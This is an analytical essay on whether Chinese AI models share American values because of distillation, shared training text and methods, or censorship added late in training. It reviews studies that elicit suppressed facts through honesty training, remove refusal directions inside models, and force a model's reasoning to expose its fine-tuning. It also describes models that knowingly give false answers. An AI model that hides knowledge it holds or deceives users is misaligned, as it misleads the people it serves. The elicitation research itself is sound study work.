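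Chinese critics also question Anthropic's motives. A memo from Fudan University (2026) notes that Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for American controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic openly supports those controls and competes with the companies it accused. It has also been accused of taking other people's work, and Fortune (2026) reports that it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors over downloaded books.

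These interests are a reason to be careful with Anthropic's claims about what the traffic was for and how much China depends on it. They are a weaker reason to doubt that the traffic existed, given the Chinese papers that Reuters found. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

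### From copied skills to copied values

Almost everyone in this dispute is arguing about skills. Most of the traffic that Anthropic described in February consisted of bug fixes and similar tasks, and transcripts of such work contain little about casual sex or corporal punishment. A student model trained on them might still pick up some of Claude's manner, such as how it disagrees with a user or admits a mistake. But it could get its views on euthanasia from them only if values spread from one subject to others, which controlled experiments can test.

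Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distilled models became more capable even in subjects that the harvested exchanges hardly covered. But it also says that Claude's safeguards against misuse "do not transfer", which casts doubt on the idea that values are copied automatically along with skills. A model that does not learn Claude's refusal to help with a weapon may not learn its opinion of arranged marriage either.

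Some of Anthropic's safeguards are separate programs that block requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about them. A developer can also delete refusals from its training data, and most would want to. A mild preference for letting people make their own choices is harder to filter out, because it runs through thousands of ordinary replies and nobody is looking for it. Copying could therefore pass on Claude's values without its safeguards, but nothing in the disclosures shows that it passed on the values.

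*Made-in China, Thinking in America* appeared in December 2025 and tested models such as DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, so the exchanges in Anthropic's September figures could not have shaped its results. The relevant evidence is older and mostly concerns OpenAI's models. It consists of OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek, the Alibaba paper on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the claim by the NSA, CISA and FBI that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. This makes copying plausible for these models, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of their training material came from copying.

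A fairer test would compare Chinese models that show stronger and weaker signs of copying. If the values were copied from American models, Doubao, which resembled GPT-4o less than Gemini did, should give less American answers to moral questions than Qwen does. The little evidence available does not suggest this. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Doubao matched the same type of person as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. But the study used a later version of Doubao, which may have been trained differently, and the study's five types of people are too broad to settle the question.

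## The case that shared text and shared methods explain the likeness

A Chinese developer could build a model with American-like values without training it on answers from ChatGPT or Claude. American companies trained their chatbots on web pages, books and code, then rewarded them for being helpful and avoiding harm. If that process produces a model in California that is tolerant of divorce and opposed to beating children, it should produce a similar one in Hangzhou.

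Copying also can't fully explain the likeness. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* points out that even if Chinese models absorbed their values from American ones, the American models must have got those values somewhere. The most likely sources are training text and training methods, and Chinese developers can use both. The paper describes these common causes as more likely than a deliberate choice by Chinese companies, but it calls this explanation speculative because developers keep their training data secret.

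### English text and Chinese text

About half of the text on the web is in English, according to estimates from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A developer that needs trillions of words can hardly avoid training on English text, which reflects the attitudes of the people who wrote it.

DeepSeek and Alibaba train on a great deal of foreign text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training set of 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly in English and Chinese. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one of 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages.

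Some evidence suggests that values follow the language of the text. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that when R1 was asked how to receive a blessing from elders before an important occasion, it described the customs of several cultures in English but only Chinese customs in Chinese. That is only an anecdote, but prompting in Chinese also moved the survey answers of Chinese and American models slightly towards those of Chinese people.

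The mix of languages in the training data does not fully explain the likeness. If it did, Chinese models should be noticeably less American than American ones, but the surveys found almost no difference in how far the two groups leaned towards American answers. DeepSeek gave more of its training to Chinese knowledge, which shows in V3's scores on short factual questions. V3 answered 64.8% of a Chinese set correctly, compared with 59.3% for GPT-4o, while on a similar English set V3 scored 24.9% and GPT-4o 38.2%. The extra Chinese text evidently changed V3's knowledge much more than its values.

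Adding more Chinese web text to a model's training may not make it answer like the average Chinese survey respondent, because the people who write much of that text may not be typical of the Chinese public. They are probably younger, more urban and better educated than the people in a national survey. Liu and colleagues' study is consistent with this, since the choices of its 30 Chinese university students were closest to those of the two American models, but 30 students are far too few to establish it.

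### ChatGPT's answers on the web

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people have pasted its answers into blogs, forums and homework sites. Developers who collect web pages now also collect some of these answers, intentionally or not.

DeepSeek says this happened to V3. It described the model's training data in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025. The company says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no AI-generated text. But it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

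Even a small share of chatbot text could matter. DeepSeek gave no figure, but if one token in a thousand came from a chatbot, V3's base model would have read 14.8 billion tokens of chatbot text. DeepSeek later trained R1 on about 178,000 general example answers averaging 1,420 tokens each, or roughly 250 million tokens, so the accidental chatbot text would be nearly 60 times as long. A base model with that much exposure could already imitate ChatGPT quite well, and a short period of training as an assistant might bring out that style, even if every example answer came from DeepSeek.

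American models have the same exposure, which may be why the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 also misidentified itself in Lee and colleagues' tests.

DeepSeek also told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this denial as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but he said other laboratories had repeated DeepSeek's method and got good results without OpenAI's examples.

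Sun and Tunstall were discussing how R1 learned to solve mathematics and coding problems, but R1's answers on euthanasia or casual sex could have come from a different part of the training. DeepSeek's denial, as reported, does not cover ordinary conversation or mention Claude, which American security agencies later accused the company of using.

DeepSeek's other disclosures leave large gaps. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, gives the company zero for disclosure of how it acquired its data, which public datasets it used and what instructions it gave to the people who wrote examples. The report also says that DeepSeek did not fully explain what data it added between V3 and R1, and quotes a DeepSeek policy page saying that the company licenses data from third parties. The supplement does not mention licensed data, though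 the e-books might have come from a licensing deal.

### Ready-made training sets

A developer can also download example answers that someone else has collected. In 2023, Stanford researchers published Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. A Chinese model trained on Alpaca would learn from the OpenAI model's answers even if its developer had no OpenAI account.

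Training on these datasets is indirect distillation, so it falls partly under the copying explanation. But developers everywhere can use the same datasets. If a French and a Chinese company both download Alpaca, their models may come to resemble each other and ChatGPT. DeepSeek has not named the public datasets it used, so outsiders can't tell how much indirect distillation contributed to its models.

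Other public datasets record which of several answers people judged better. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on the first Qwen models, reports how often Alibaba's reward model picked the answer people had preferred when tested on datasets from Anthropic, OpenAI and Stanford. Alibaba trained the reward model first on a large general collection of comparisons and then on ratings from its own annotators.

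| Whose preferences | After the first step | After training on Alibaba's annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's annotators | 62.7% | 74.8% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 76.5% | 74.0% |

The reward model's agreement with Anthropic's data fell by only 2.5 points after it was trained on the preferences of Alibaba's annotators. The drop should have been much larger if the two groups had wanted very different things from an assistant. This is decent evidence that Alibaba and Anthropic were rewarding similar behaviour as early as 2023, without either company copying the other's answers. But these datasets are about helpfulness, and people who agree on what makes a recipe good can still disagree on moral and political questions such as abortion.

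### Helpful, honest and harmless

In 2021, Anthropic researchers proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, which has since become a standard aim in the industry. Chinese laboratories adopted many of the American methods for pursuing it. The first Qwen models used OpenAI's format for marking who is speaking in a conversation, OpenAI's general approach to learning from human ratings, and an Anthropic technique for the first step of training the reward model. For R1, DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

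Training models to be harmless could explain a good part of the survey results. The moral questionnaire's statements about care, which Americans rated much higher than Chinese people did, are largely about not hurting people. Such training should therefore bring any model's answers closer to Americans', even if its trainers are Chinese and have never thought about American values.

The argument works less well for the World Values Survey. Corporal punishment hurts somebody, so a model trained to be harmless might well object to it. Tolerance of homosexuality is harder to explain this way. A reviewer who thinks condemning gay people is harmful will reward a tolerant answer, but one who thinks homosexuality harms families might reward a disapproving one. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* makes a similar point, that harmlessness depends on prior assumptions about what counts as harm. Chinese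 developers may have got those assumptions from their own fairly liberal staff or from the models' training text.

### Models that judge their own answers

By late 2024, DeepSeek was relying heavily on its own models for feedback. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the example answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and that people checked them for accuracy. For broader tasks with no single right answer, the company used constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model judges answers against written principles. V3 itself was the judge and voted several times on each answer.

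V3 was a good enough judge that DeepSeek had little need for an American one. On RewardBench, a public test of whether a model can pick the better of two answers, V3 scored 87.0%, or 89.6% by majority of six votes. The best version of GPT-4o scored 86.7%, and the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.7%. On questions like these, using V3 instead of Claude as the judge would have made little difference to which answers won.

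Judging its own answers can strengthen a model's existing preferences. Suppose V3 has to choose between advising a woman to decide for herself about a job abroad and advising her to defer to her parents, and that it favors the first answer in 70% of single votes. If it votes five times independently and the majority wins, the first answer wins with probability

C(5,3)(0.7)³(0.3)² + C(5,4)(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.84.

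Voting removes random mistakes, but it also turns a moderate preference into a fairly consistent one, which training then rewards. (The numbers are invented.)

A judging prompt that DeepSeek published with the R1 paper could have a similar effect. The judge has to write its own answer first and then compare the two candidates with it. The criteria are helpfulness, relevance and conciseness, with some credit for creativity. Because none of them concerns morality, the judge's own answer to a moral dilemma is likely to become the standard for the other two.

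Alibaba used a similar system for Qwen3. Some rewards came from fixed rules, some from a reward model trained on human preferences, and some from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared Qwen3's answers with a reference answer. Earlier Qwen models also generated trillions of tokens of Qwen3's pretraining text, including textbooks, instructions, and questions with answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was one of the models that leaned American in the surveys, so Qwen3 could have acquired those values from another Alibaba model.

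None of this shows where the values originally came from. Qwen2.5 could have got them from English web pages, without copying a foreign model, or from GPT-4's answers. In either case, its successors could inherit them even if Alibaba never used GPT-4 again. The same is true of DeepSeek's reliance on V2.5.

Developers also use American models to grade their own. DeepSeek tested V3's open-ended answers on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, two benchmarks in which GPT-4 Turbo picks the better of two replies. V3 won 85.5% of comparisons on the first and 70.0% on the second. If a company uses such scores to choose between draft versions of a model, it will tend to keep the version GPT-4 Turbo rates higher, even if it never trains on GPT-4 Turbo's output. The effect on moral answers is probably small, because these benchmarks contain many coding and practical requests.

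### Do capable models converge?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the shared-causes explanation its broadest support. It found that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable. The researchers tested 23 models on 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two events at a time, asked which it preferred, and repeated the question with the order reversed.

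From these choices they estimated how much each model valued each event. Their method gives an event x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is worth one point more than y and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers then compared the models' lists of values by cosine similarity, the measure used in the survey study.

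Across different model families, models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had more similar values. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that pretraining on overlapping text causes this, but they did not test the explanation by varying the text.

Part of the convergence may just reflect better measurement. The weaker models in the study were less consistent, and inconsistency makes two models look less alike than they are. If their errors are independent, the correlation between their measured values is roughly

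observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

If the true correlation between two models is 0.8, the measured correlation would be 0.4 when both have reliabilities of 0.5, and 0.76 when both have reliabilities of 0.95. The models would appear nearly twice as similar even though their underlying values had not changed.

More capable models tend to be newer. They have been trained on more chatbot text, and their developers have had more chances to distil rival models, so copying would also produce some convergence.

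The shared values also differ from those of Americans as a whole. On 150 proposals for US policy, the models clustered together and leaned left, so they resembled one part of American opinion. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued American lives less than Chinese ones, a ranking few Americans would endorse.

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study found that models cluster tightly, and Wasson and colleagues' study found similar average rankings. Both results are what one would expect if values had converged, but neither study shows that convergence increases with capability or that shared text causes it.

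### Where the two explanations disagree

Both explanations predict that finished Chinese and American assistants will give similar answers, so more surveys of them won't do much to show which explanation is right. The explanations make different predictions in three other cases.

| Models to test | If shared text and methods explain the likeness | If copying explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | They already lean American, or start to after any training in helpfulness and harmlessness | They lean American only weakly until they train on an American model's answers |
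| Models from before chatbot text was common | Chinese models lean about as far as American ones | Chinese models lean less |
| Models from laboratories with no known distillation | They lean about as far as DeepSeek or Qwen | They lean less |

The survey study does not test the first two predictions, because all twenty of its models are finished assistants that came out after ChatGPT.

Testing a base model takes some care because it doesn't answer as one consistent speaker. One method is to give it the start of a survey form and record the probability of each rating as the next token. The result reflects the mix of people the model predicts would fill in the form, so researchers would need to try many versions of the form in both languages. Qwen3's base models would be a poor choice because their training data includes so much text generated by earlier Qwen assistants. V3's base model would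 be better, although the web pages in its training data contain some OpenAI answers.

An older model would avoid most of that problem. Tsinghua University published GLM-130B, trained on English and Chinese text, in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. If GLM-130B leans towards American answers as much as American models of that time do, Chinese developers did not need ChatGPT to produce that lean. If it doesn't, the lean in newer Chinese models probably came from something later, which could be copying, accidental exposure to chatbot text, or training in harmlessness. Researchers could separate these causes by training two copies of GLM-130B to be harmless, one with human ratings and the other with ChatGPT's answers.

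*Made-in China, Thinking in America* partly tests the third prediction. It includes models from Baidu, Baichuan and 01.AI, which are not among the six companies that the American security agencies accused of distillation in September 2026. These models leaned towards Americans on the moral questionnaire, as did every other model tested. This is some evidence for shared causes, but not strong evidence, because a company that nobody has accused may still have distilled an American model or trained on a public set of ChatGPT's answers.

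## The case that the censorship is a thin, late layer

The political answers need a different explanation from the ordinary values, because ChatGPT's usual answers would not teach a model to call Taiwan part of China's "sacred territory". The simplest explanation is that developers add the censorship at the end of training. On this view, a Chinese model learns the facts about the Tiananmen killings during pretraining, much as an American model does. Post-training then teaches it to refuse or give the official line, but does not erase what it learned.

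On this view, the model still holds the facts, it learned to suppress them in post-training, and the suppression is thin enough that a small change to the model or its input undoes it. There is strong evidence that several models hold many of the facts, but the evidence is more mixed on when they learned to suppress them and how thin the suppression is.

### Facts the models hold but usually deny

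The main evidence comes from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, which Helena Casademunt, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues published in March 2026. They wanted to study models that give false answers despite having learned the correct information, and with Chinese models they could do this without first training a dishonest model.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Hong Kong and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and another model scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest scores, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To get reference facts, they used 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, an American model without this censorship. They kept a fact only if it appeared at least three times and Google's Gemini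 judged it correct. That left over 1,500 facts, about 17 per question.

Qwen3 sometimes stated facts that it usually denied. When asked about the Uyghurs, for example, it mostly gave false answers but occasionally gave a true one that included several of the reference facts. A model that had never learned those facts could produce them only by luck.

The researchers then tried to get the models to state more of the facts without telling them any. One method was brief additional honesty training on conversations unrelated to the 12 subjects. In these conversations, an assistant gives an answer that may be misleading, the user asks whether it was honest, and the model learns to reply truthfully.

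This had a large effect on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a fairly small model. The table pools ten answers to each question and counts a fact as revealed if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it.

| Reference facts | Before honesty training | After honesty training | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | 26% | 73% | 98% |
| Contradicted | 44% | 20% | 1% |
| Never mentioned | 30% | 7% | 1% |

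A user who asks only once would see less improvement. The average single answer contained 14% of the facts before the training and 52% after it, and the share of answers with at least one falsehood fell from 45% to 37%.

Qwen3-32B had less room to improve, since it already gave 69% of the facts over ten answers without any help. Honesty training raised that to 77%. Without training, showing it examples of truthful answers to unrelated questions raised the share from 69% to 86%. The same approach raised it from 26% to 92% for DeepSeek-R1-0528, from 41% to 87% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 40% to 67% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. No method removed all the falsehoods. Even R1, which improved most, still included a falsehood in 13% of its answers.

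Sometimes changing the language of a question is enough to avoid the censorship. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, put 32 sensitive questions to GLM-Z1 in English, and the model answered all of them in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship.

The way Casademunt and colleagues chose their questions limits what the percentages mean. Their scoring gave a refusal 50 points out of 100 and a false answer close to 0, so the lowest-scoring questions were mostly ones that Qwen3-32B answered falsely. In their summary of the study, they write that they preferred questions that drew a mix of true and false answers to questions that a model always refuses. The percentages therefore don't measure how much Qwen knows about sensitive subjects in general, or whether it knows the answers to questions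 it never attempts.

Some of the facts are also easy to guess. A model that has started to assume the worst of the Chinese government will say that police used force against demonstrators, and it will often be right even if it has never read about the event. The list also includes facts that are much harder to guess, such as that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired the dissident manifesto Charter 08. Scoring only facts that specific would make a stronger test.

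The result also doesn't apply to every Chinese model. GLM, Kimi and Xiaomi's MiMo already scored high on these questions, so there was much less hidden knowledge to find.

### Where the facts came from

Casademunt and colleagues give good reasons to think that the honesty training did not supply the facts. The training conversations did not mention the censored subjects, so they could not have taught Qwen, for example, when Falun Gong's founder left China. The methods that changed only the input also brought out many facts, without any training. This matters because if the honesty training had supplied the facts, the experiment would show only that Qwen can learn them.

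The researchers also considered whether an American model could have passed on the facts indirectly. They had Claude and Qwen each write honesty conversations, and Qwen's generally worked better. The final test used conversations written by Qwen3-32B, so the smaller Qwen learned from another censored Chinese model.

One of their control experiments complicates this slightly. Training on Alpaca, a public dataset of an OpenAI model's answers, also made the Qwen models more truthful, but the benefit disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the answers. The researchers suggest that the original answers may have moved Qwen towards non-Chinese values. Qwen is unlikely to have learned much about Falun Gong from Alpaca, but the dataset's American style may have made it more likely to state facts it had already learned.

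All this shows that the facts were in the weights before the experiment began, but not how they got there. Qwen could have learned them from news sites and encyclopedias, or from ChatGPT answers people had posted on the web.

### Models that can judge their own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether their own earlier answers were true, presenting each answer as if another model had written it. They scored these judgments by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers the model flagged and the share of true answers it accepted. Random guessing scores 50%.

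Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its false answers and accepted 92% of its true ones, for a balanced accuracy of 86%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 92% on the same answers. The gap was wider for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, at 83% against 96%, because it wrongly flagged 29% of its true answers. (The researchers left out answers that were hard to classify as either true or false, which makes the task easier for every judge.)

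The smaller model did far worse when the researchers asked it directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased. It flagged a problem in 21% of its false answers and 52% of its true ones, so the answers it flagged were more likely to be true than the ones it didn't.

A model that can pick out its own false statements presumably has some access to the truth, though it might instead be recognising the style of official statements. When researchers had DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 continue a text about a censored Chinese chatbot, the models often added more examples, each with a sensitive question, the official reply and a franker reply. They evidently know what censored answers sound like. A model could use that knowledge to flag a paragraph about ethnic harmony in Xinjiang as false without knowing any particular fact about the camps. Researchers could check this by having the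 models judge true statements written in official language and false ones written in the style of a human rights report.

### What researchers have found inside the models

Researchers can also look for the censorship inside the network. As a model reads a question, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers. If the lists for sensitive questions differ from those for ordinary ones in a consistent way, that difference is called a direction. Researchers can remove the direction and test whether the model still censors its answers.

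Frank looked for such a direction in nine open-weight models, using 24 politically sensitive questions and 24 similar questions on other subjects. A simple classifier separated the two groups perfectly in every model, but this means very little. With only 48 questions and about 4,000 numbers for each, the classifier could do the same after he shuffled the labels at random.

A better test is to train the classifier on five sensitive subjects and try it on a sixth. At each model's best layer, it was right 92% to 100% of the time, compared with about 50% for shuffled labels. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 98%, the same as Qwen3-8B. Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model, also recognised sensitive questions but never refused one in English. A model can therefore recognise that a question is politically sensitive without being censored. The censored models differ in how they respond to such questions, which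 fits the idea that later training taught them the response.

Frank then removed the political direction with the formula

h′ = h − α(h · v)v,

where h is the list of numbers at one layer, v is the direction (with length 1), and α sets the strength of the change. He reports that this gave accurate answers in three of four models. However, the counts are less impressive than that sounds. Across GLM-4-9B, a small distilled version of R1 and Phi-4-mini, the number of accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and the number of evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. Phi-4-mini is American, so it had no Chinese censorship to remove.

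Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but began to make things up. It replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, for example, and only about 1% of its 96 answers were accurate. Frank concludes that this model stores its knowledge of the events together with the signal that triggers the censorship. If so, removing the censorship would also damage that knowledge.

The strength of the change may also explain the substitutions. Setting α to 1 removes the direction exactly, but Frank used values from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B. The formula multiplies the amount of the direction present by 1 − α, so α = 8 leaves seven times the original amount, pointing the opposite way. That might make a model lose track of the subject even if it stores its knowledge separately. Strength alone doesn't seem to be the cause, though, because Frank also removed a direction for harmful requests and didn't see the model substitute one event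 for another.

His results also suggest that no single direction controls refusals across all subjects. A direction calculated from Tiananmen questions eliminated Qwen3-8B's refusals on Tiananmen, but one calculated from eight subjects together reduced refusals across those subjects only from about 24% to 18%.

Refusals can also fall while falsehoods rise. Casademunt and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking that had been altered to stop it refusing. It refused less than 1% of the questions, compared with 18% for the original. But the share of answers containing a falsehood rose from 45% to 58%, so removing the refusals mostly exposed another form of censorship.

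Newer models may have several learned responses. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, a single-author write-up from May 2026, describes three in Qwen3.5-9B, depending on the subject. Frank asked the same model 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. He counted no refusals, though two answers were short stock scripts. An AI judge gave the rest the highest possible score for official framing. Both accounts concern one small model, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies offer to the public.

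Better evidence suggests that the political response is separate from ordinary safety training. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports a method that removed political refusals from an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without retraining it, and the model still did well on a standard test of refusing harmful requests. Frank found that the political and harmful-request directions were almost unrelated in Qwen3-8B and the distilled R1.

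"Late" here refers to the order of training, not the position in the network. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) traces refusals in Qwen3-8B to a small component in the middle layers that starts the refusal and several later ones that strengthen it. It reports the same general arrangement in Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. The starting component contributes less than 1% of the direct push towards a refusal, so a search for only the largest contributions would miss it.

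A compact mechanism inside a model can arise without deliberate training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared models without deciding in advance which differences to look for. It found an internal feature for agreement with the Chinese government in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama. Llama probably picked this up from its training text rather than from a deliberate effort by Meta, and Qwen could have picked up some of its outlook on China in the same way.

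### When the models learned it

A behaviour that is easy to remove may still have been learned early. An assistant that normally writes formal English will switch to slang after a few examples, although it learned both styles in pretraining. Similarly, a base model trained on Chinese state media and foreign newspapers can give either account of Xinjiang, and honesty training might only make it favour the foreign one.

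To find out when the censorship was added, researchers have to compare models before and after a stage of training. DeepSeek provides the clearest case. R1 censored much more than V3 in English, and both came from the same base model, so pretraining can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show where V3's milder censorship came from.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) provide similar evidence for Qwen2.5. They trained a base version to imitate the finished assistant's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. If post-training had only taught Qwen general assistant behaviour, the imitation should have worked about as well on questions about China as on other questions.

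The differences remained larger on China-sensitive prompts, and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 showed no comparable gap. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of the difference. The politically relevant groups scored 0.54 or 0.30, depending on the measure of difference used, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order would score about 0.16. This suggests that post-training changed how Qwen2.5 handles Chinese politics in particular, though only two of the 518 groups were politically relevant. Haselhorst and colleagues do not call the change deliberate.

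The main evidence against a late origin comes from *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026), which tested the base version of Qwen3-8B. Sanchez wrote 31 true statements about sensitive subjects, each with false alternatives that matched official accounts, and checked which statement the model gave the highest probability. It was the true one for 8 of 9 neutrally worded items, but for only 6 of 22 more pointed ones.

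Sanchez interprets this as suppression that grows as the wording becomes more critical. If he is right, Qwen3 had learned some of its censorship before anyone trained it to be an assistant. But the published examples have three false alternatives each, so a model choosing at random would pick the true statement for 5 or 6 of the 22 items. The base model may just have had no clear preference. The pointed items also test different facts from the neutral ones, and a model could know less about them. One neutral item says that the army moved against protesters in 1989, while the most provocative item on Tiananmen says that China now censors discussion of it.

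Sanchez also trained a small add-on, with fewer than 800,000 parameters, to correct the model's preferences. With it, the model got all 15 facts in the training set right, but only 11% to 39% of the others, depending on the add-on's design and the size of the model. If one thin layer controlled the censorship, training on 15 facts should have corrected most of the others. But the result is hard to interpret, because the paper gives the success rate without the add-on as 45% in one place and 6.5% in another.

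The earlier Qwen models that wrote much of Qwen3's pretraining text may also have left out or distorted the same subjects. Censorship that Alibaba added to Qwen2.5 in post-training could then have entered Qwen3 during pretraining.

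## The case that state influence runs deeper than refusals

The government's position can reach a model through text from earlier Qwen models, before anyone trains it to be an assistant. It can also come from the Chinese web, which contains a great deal of writing that the state scripted or selected. Developers who collect Chinese pages collect some of this writing whether they want it or not.

People who think state influence runs deep usually also make a second claim, that Chinese companies' post-training goes well beyond forbidden subjects and teaches models to speak well of China in general. Either kind of influence would slant answers that no service filter would block, such as those about what other countries think of China. The two claims need separate evidence, because a model could learn a flattering view of China from its training text even if its developer did nothing to encourage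 one.

### State media in the training text

The best evidence about training text comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues, who published *State media control influences large language models* in *Nature* in May 2026. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for teaching Xi Jinping's ideas that Alibaba developed, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department. They then searched for the same writing in CulturaX, a public collection of training text taken from the web.

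About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with the state articles. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia in the collection. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the name or term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer could not remove most of this text by excluding those sites.

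OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so the researchers looked for signs that the companies' models had memorised state articles. They took 20-word phrases typical of those articles and gave each model the first ten words. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text. They trained some versions on government-scripted news, others on unscripted news from state-controlled media covering the same subjects and dates, and others on random Chinese web pages. They then gave each version ordinary post-training in English.

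After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two kinds of text shifted its answers in the same direction, but less strongly. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country". The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

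The English post-training did not undo any of this. A developer could therefore write no example answers about China and still end up with a model that repeats official claims.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much state media affects a commercial model. The researchers trained Llama on a concentrated set of articles late in its training, while a commercial model's training data has them scattered among trillions of other words. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they acknowledge they can't tell how closely their procedure resembles what large companies do.

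### Why this does not explain the gap with American models

The same study includes the tests that Fortune reported, in which Claude and GPT models gave answers more favourable to China's leaders in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants also compared unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, and judged the one originally written in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%. The difference between the languages also appeared with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

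The researchers then looked for the same pattern in 37 countries other than China. They chose countries that are each home to more than 70% of a language's speakers, because much of the text in that language is likely to come from the country's own media. They asked GPT and Claude models about each country's government in English and in the local language. In countries with little press freedom, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable than the English ones. In the countries with the freest media, the answers differed little, or the local-language ones were slightly more critical.

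This is a correlation, and countries with a free press differ from those without one in many other ways, including how much people publish online. But the pattern is hard to explain as a deliberate choice by OpenAI or Anthropic, since neither company has an obvious reason to favor the government of Turkmenistan, for example.

The same evidence shows that training text alone can't explain the difference between Chinese and American models. American models were also trained on state media, yet in Pan and Xu's study they refused far fewer questions about China, even when asked in Chinese.

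Chinese models might still absorb more of the official view. Their developers probably use a larger share of Chinese text, and Chinese rules require them to filter out illegal material, which can include criticism of the government. Suppose that 20 of every 100 pages about an event repeat the official account, 20 criticise it and 60 do neither. A developer who removes 15 of the critical pages changes the ratio of official to critical pages from 1:1 to 4:1 without adding any propaganda. (The numbers are invented.)

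State media in the training data explains official-line answers better than it explains refusals. A model can learn from newspaper articles to call Taiwan an inalienable part of China, but those articles don't contain refusals to answer questions, so it has to learn to refuse from something else. State media also doesn't explain why R1 gave many more official-line answers than V3.

### Qwen on China's reputation

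In February 2026, Alex Colville of the China Media Project looked for the effects of broad post-training by asking Qwen3, "What is China's international reputation?" Its answer included only good things, such as renewable energy, foreign investment and poverty reduction. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that opinions of China around the world were broadly negative, though they had recently improved.

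Colville then used thought token forcing, in which the user writes the beginning of the model's reasoning and the model continues it. He began with "I need to remember my fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China." He then wrote that every answer would do certain things, and ended with the number 1 and a colon.

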